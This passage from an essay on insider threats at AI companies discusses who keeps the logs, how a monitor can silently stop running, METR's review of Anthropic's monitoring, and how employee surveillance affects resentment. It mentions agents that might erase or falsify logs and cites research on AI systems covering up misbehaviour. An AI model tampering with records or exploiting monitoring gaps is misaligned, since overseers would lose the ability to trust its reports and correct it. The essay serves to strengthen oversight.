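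Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. This is a fair description of the possible damage, but it is too strong as a guide to defence because many of the useful checks differ. It also fits the intern's case awkwardly, since the agent that applies the wrong figure is at most an unwitting insider. A company that examined the agent for disloyalty would find nothing wrong, and the incorrect figure of three seconds would still be on the page.

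### Who keeps the logs?

Monitoring depends on records that whoever is being monitored can't change. In CERT's files, one group of insiders programmed their employer's computers to erase the evidence, and another insider wrote a false log entry to frame his supervisor. An agent with broad permissions might be able to do either.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) finds that agents still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case Rein cites, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though the run continued for about another two and a half hours. But records help only if the agent can't tamper with them. Rein would therefore treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it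 as carefully as any other security-critical system.

The logs need a custodian outside both the monitored team and its agents. The team's accounts and its agents' credentials should be able to add entries but not alter or delete them. The custodian should also report to a different manager, because a team leader who controls the records can quietly stop keeping them.

The custodian also has to check that the monitors are running. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on chats with contractors, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) remarks that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. A filter that is off looks much like one with nothing to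 block, and the state agency whose manager silenced a security notice had the same problem. A harmless test message every hour would show whether the filter is running.

The best outside evidence on how well a leading AI company watches its own agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its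 methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its monitors and could not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. More independent access is possible in principle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part.

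According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has extended its monitoring beyond high-risk tests and training to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. This monitoring is "offline", meaning that it examines records after the event, so it can help limit damage but can't stop a release that takes a few seconds. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

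All of this concerns agents that misbehave. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic would notice an employee's false entry in an internal document, and a monitor that looks for disobedient agents isn't designed to flag an obedient one that has read the entry. Delaney and colleagues report that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against the most sophisticated human insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. They propose that companies describe their insider defences to regulators in confidence, because a public description could help an insider evade them.

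### Surveillance and resentment

Monitoring employees may turn some of them into the insider threats it is meant to catch. In CERT's model of sabotage, sanctions calm some disgruntled employees and anger others, and constant surveillance could have a similar effect. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) reports a field study and a laboratory experiment that support this concern. Monitored people were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among those who thought their employer treated them fairly.

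CERT has taken the objection seriously. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Savinda and colleagues argue that insider-threat programmes rely too heavily on restricting, watching and punishing people. They recommend balancing these with practices that give staff reasons to care about the organisation. They looked at how engaged staff were in their jobs, how connected they felt to colleagues, and how supported they felt by the organisation. Support seemed the most promising of the three, because organisations whose staff felt supported tended to report less insider misbehaviour.

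The study was exploratory, relying on a few past incidents and a small survey. Causation could also run the other way, since an employer that has suffered from insiders may become harsher. And support would do little to change the mind of someone like Montes, who spied out of political conviction while winning promotions and awards. The research doesn't show that treating employees well can replace monitoring. But fair treatment is worthwhile even if it prevents no sabotage, and it is a small burden compared with the damage that one saboteur can do.

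Much of the resentment also depends on what a company watches. Recording keystrokes, moods and bank balances treats every employee as a suspect, and does very little to catch small changes to shared content. Checking the 200 daily edits that feed releases and payments applies the same rule to interns and senior engineers, and requires no judgment about either. A company can log everything agents do and test them all night without causing resentment, and the only likely objection is the cost.
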